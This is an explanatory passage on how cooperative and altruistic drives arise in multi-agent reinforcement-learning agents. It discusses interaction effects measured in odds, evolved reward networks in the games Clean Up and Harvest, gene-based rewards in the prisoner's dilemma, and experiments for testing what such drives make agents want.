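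The drive raises helping by 55 points with payoffs and by 35 points without them, so the interaction is 55 − 35 = 20 points. If the effects of the drive and the payoffs just added up, agents with both would help 5 + 35 + 30 = 70% of the time, but they help 90% of the time. The payoffs may have taught skills that made the drive more effective, but the interaction alone doesn't establish this.

That would be premature, because percentages can mislead here. When agents choose with some randomness, each term in the helping inequality multiplies the odds of helping. Past payoffs raise those odds about tenfold in agents without the drive, from 5:95 to 35:65. The same increase in odds would raise helping among agents with the drive from 40% to about 87%, only slightly below the observed 90%. Most of the apparent interaction therefore comes from measuring helping in percentages rather than odds.

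Other results would favour one side of the dispute more clearly. If agents with the drive but no past payoffs helped only 8% of the time, and those with both still helped 90%, the drive would be nearly useless without the practice that payoffs encouraged. If both groups helped equally often, there would be little reason to risk payoffs in training. Past payoffs could even reduce helping, as toys did among the toddlers.

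A low rate without payoffs might also occur because the agents never learned to carry food. The researcher can give all four groups the same practice delivering food with no partner present, then see whether the gap remains.

Explaining the 35% in the top right requires a second test, in which the agents keep learning. If their helping falls towards 5%, it was a habit. If it stays near 35%, they may have learned an internal reward like the one in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agents. The researcher could then switch off the part of the agent that produces this reward, if it can be found, and see whether helping fades.

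Yoshida and Man's agents with and without coupling roughly fill the left-hand column. To fill the right-hand column, a researcher could train new agents in a corridor where a fed partner sends something useful back, then test them in the original corridor.

### Drives that evolve

Payoffs can also shape the drive itself. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) uses a process modelled on natural selection to find a social reward instead of writing one by hand. The agents played Clean Up, the game with the dirty river, and Harvest, in which apples grow back more slowly where few are left and not at all once a patch is bare. Each agent in Harvest gains by picking quickly, but the group gets more if everyone holds back.

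An agent's reward was its own payoff plus the output of a small neural network, the reward network, which took every player's recent rewards as input. The agent's policy changed through learning during its lifetime, while its reward network stayed fixed. Reward networks changed more slowly, through selection that copied successful ones with small random changes.

The result depended on whose returns determined selection. When each agent had its own reward network and was selected for its own returns, groups of randomly chosen agents did no better in Clean Up than agents without such networks, whose total return was about zero. In Harvest, they did only moderately better. In an invented example, one agent cleans the river and collects 10 apples while the other four collect 20 each. Selection on individual returns would copy any of the four before the cleaner, although they all depend on its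 work.

Wang and colleagues then gave all five players in a game the same reward network. They still selected policies on individual returns, but selected reward networks on the group's total, which would be 90 apples in the example. The groups did about as well as agents with the hand-written inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues had used. Individual reward networks also worked well if cooperative agents played mostly with each other, but this matching didn't help without a reward network.

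The evolved drives differed between the games. Wang and colleagues interpret the Clean Up network as simply making other agents' rewards rewarding. The Harvest network had two large weights of opposite sign, which they think may have helped keep others from taking too many apples. An evolved social drive is therefore not necessarily simple kindness. The agents had perfect knowledge of each other's rewards, so the study doesn't address how an agent could work out how another is doing.

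These results give only limited support to the hope that living among other agents produces kindness. To get cooperation, Wang and colleagues had to make selection act on the group or let cooperators meet each other. They suggest that in people, a shared reward network might represent a cultural norm, which spreads because groups that hold it do well. If so, what evolves need not be innate.

### Why an agent has a drive and what the drive makes it want

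Selection on the group's success explains why Wang and colleagues' agents have a social reward. But the group's success in selection is not part of an agent's reward function, so it does not follow that the agent cleans the river for the sake of that success. Once the network has evolved, other agents' apples can raise the agent's reward directly. Similarly, natural selection favoured hunger because animals that ate survived, but a hungry animal wants food.

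A motive is therefore not selfish just because the drive behind it once brought a payoff. If it were, hardly any human kindness would count as genuine, since our social instincts presumably evolved because they helped our ancestors or their relatives survive and reproduce.

A designer can also write in a reward that evolution might have produced. In the gene-based reward of Rosseau and colleagues, two agents that share three of four genes each add 0.75 of the other's payoff to their own. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma pays each agent 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, pays the defector 4 and the cooperator 0. With the gene-based reward, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25, against 4 for exploiting it. Cooperating with a defector is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, against 1.75 for defecting too. Each agent does best to cooperate whatever the other does,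 so the dilemma becomes what Rosseau and colleagues call a harmony game. An agent with an evolved reward of the same form would have the same reasons to cooperate.

A researcher can find out what an evolved drive makes an agent want by freezing the reward network and using it to train new agents where nobody can help them in return, such as in the game Dictate, which has two separate rooms. If these agents send apples to the other room and agents without the network do not, the drive makes agents help without getting anything back, even though getting something back shaped how the drive evolved.

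A drive's origin can still suggest where it will fail. Byrnes is sceptical of evolving social instincts in simulations, partly because the search would take a great deal of computation and partly because the instincts might apply to the other simulated agents and not to people. A researcher could test for this limit by adding a hungry outsider whose meals never counted towards the group's score during selection. If the agents feed their companions and ignore the outsider, their concern may extend only to agents whose meals counted.
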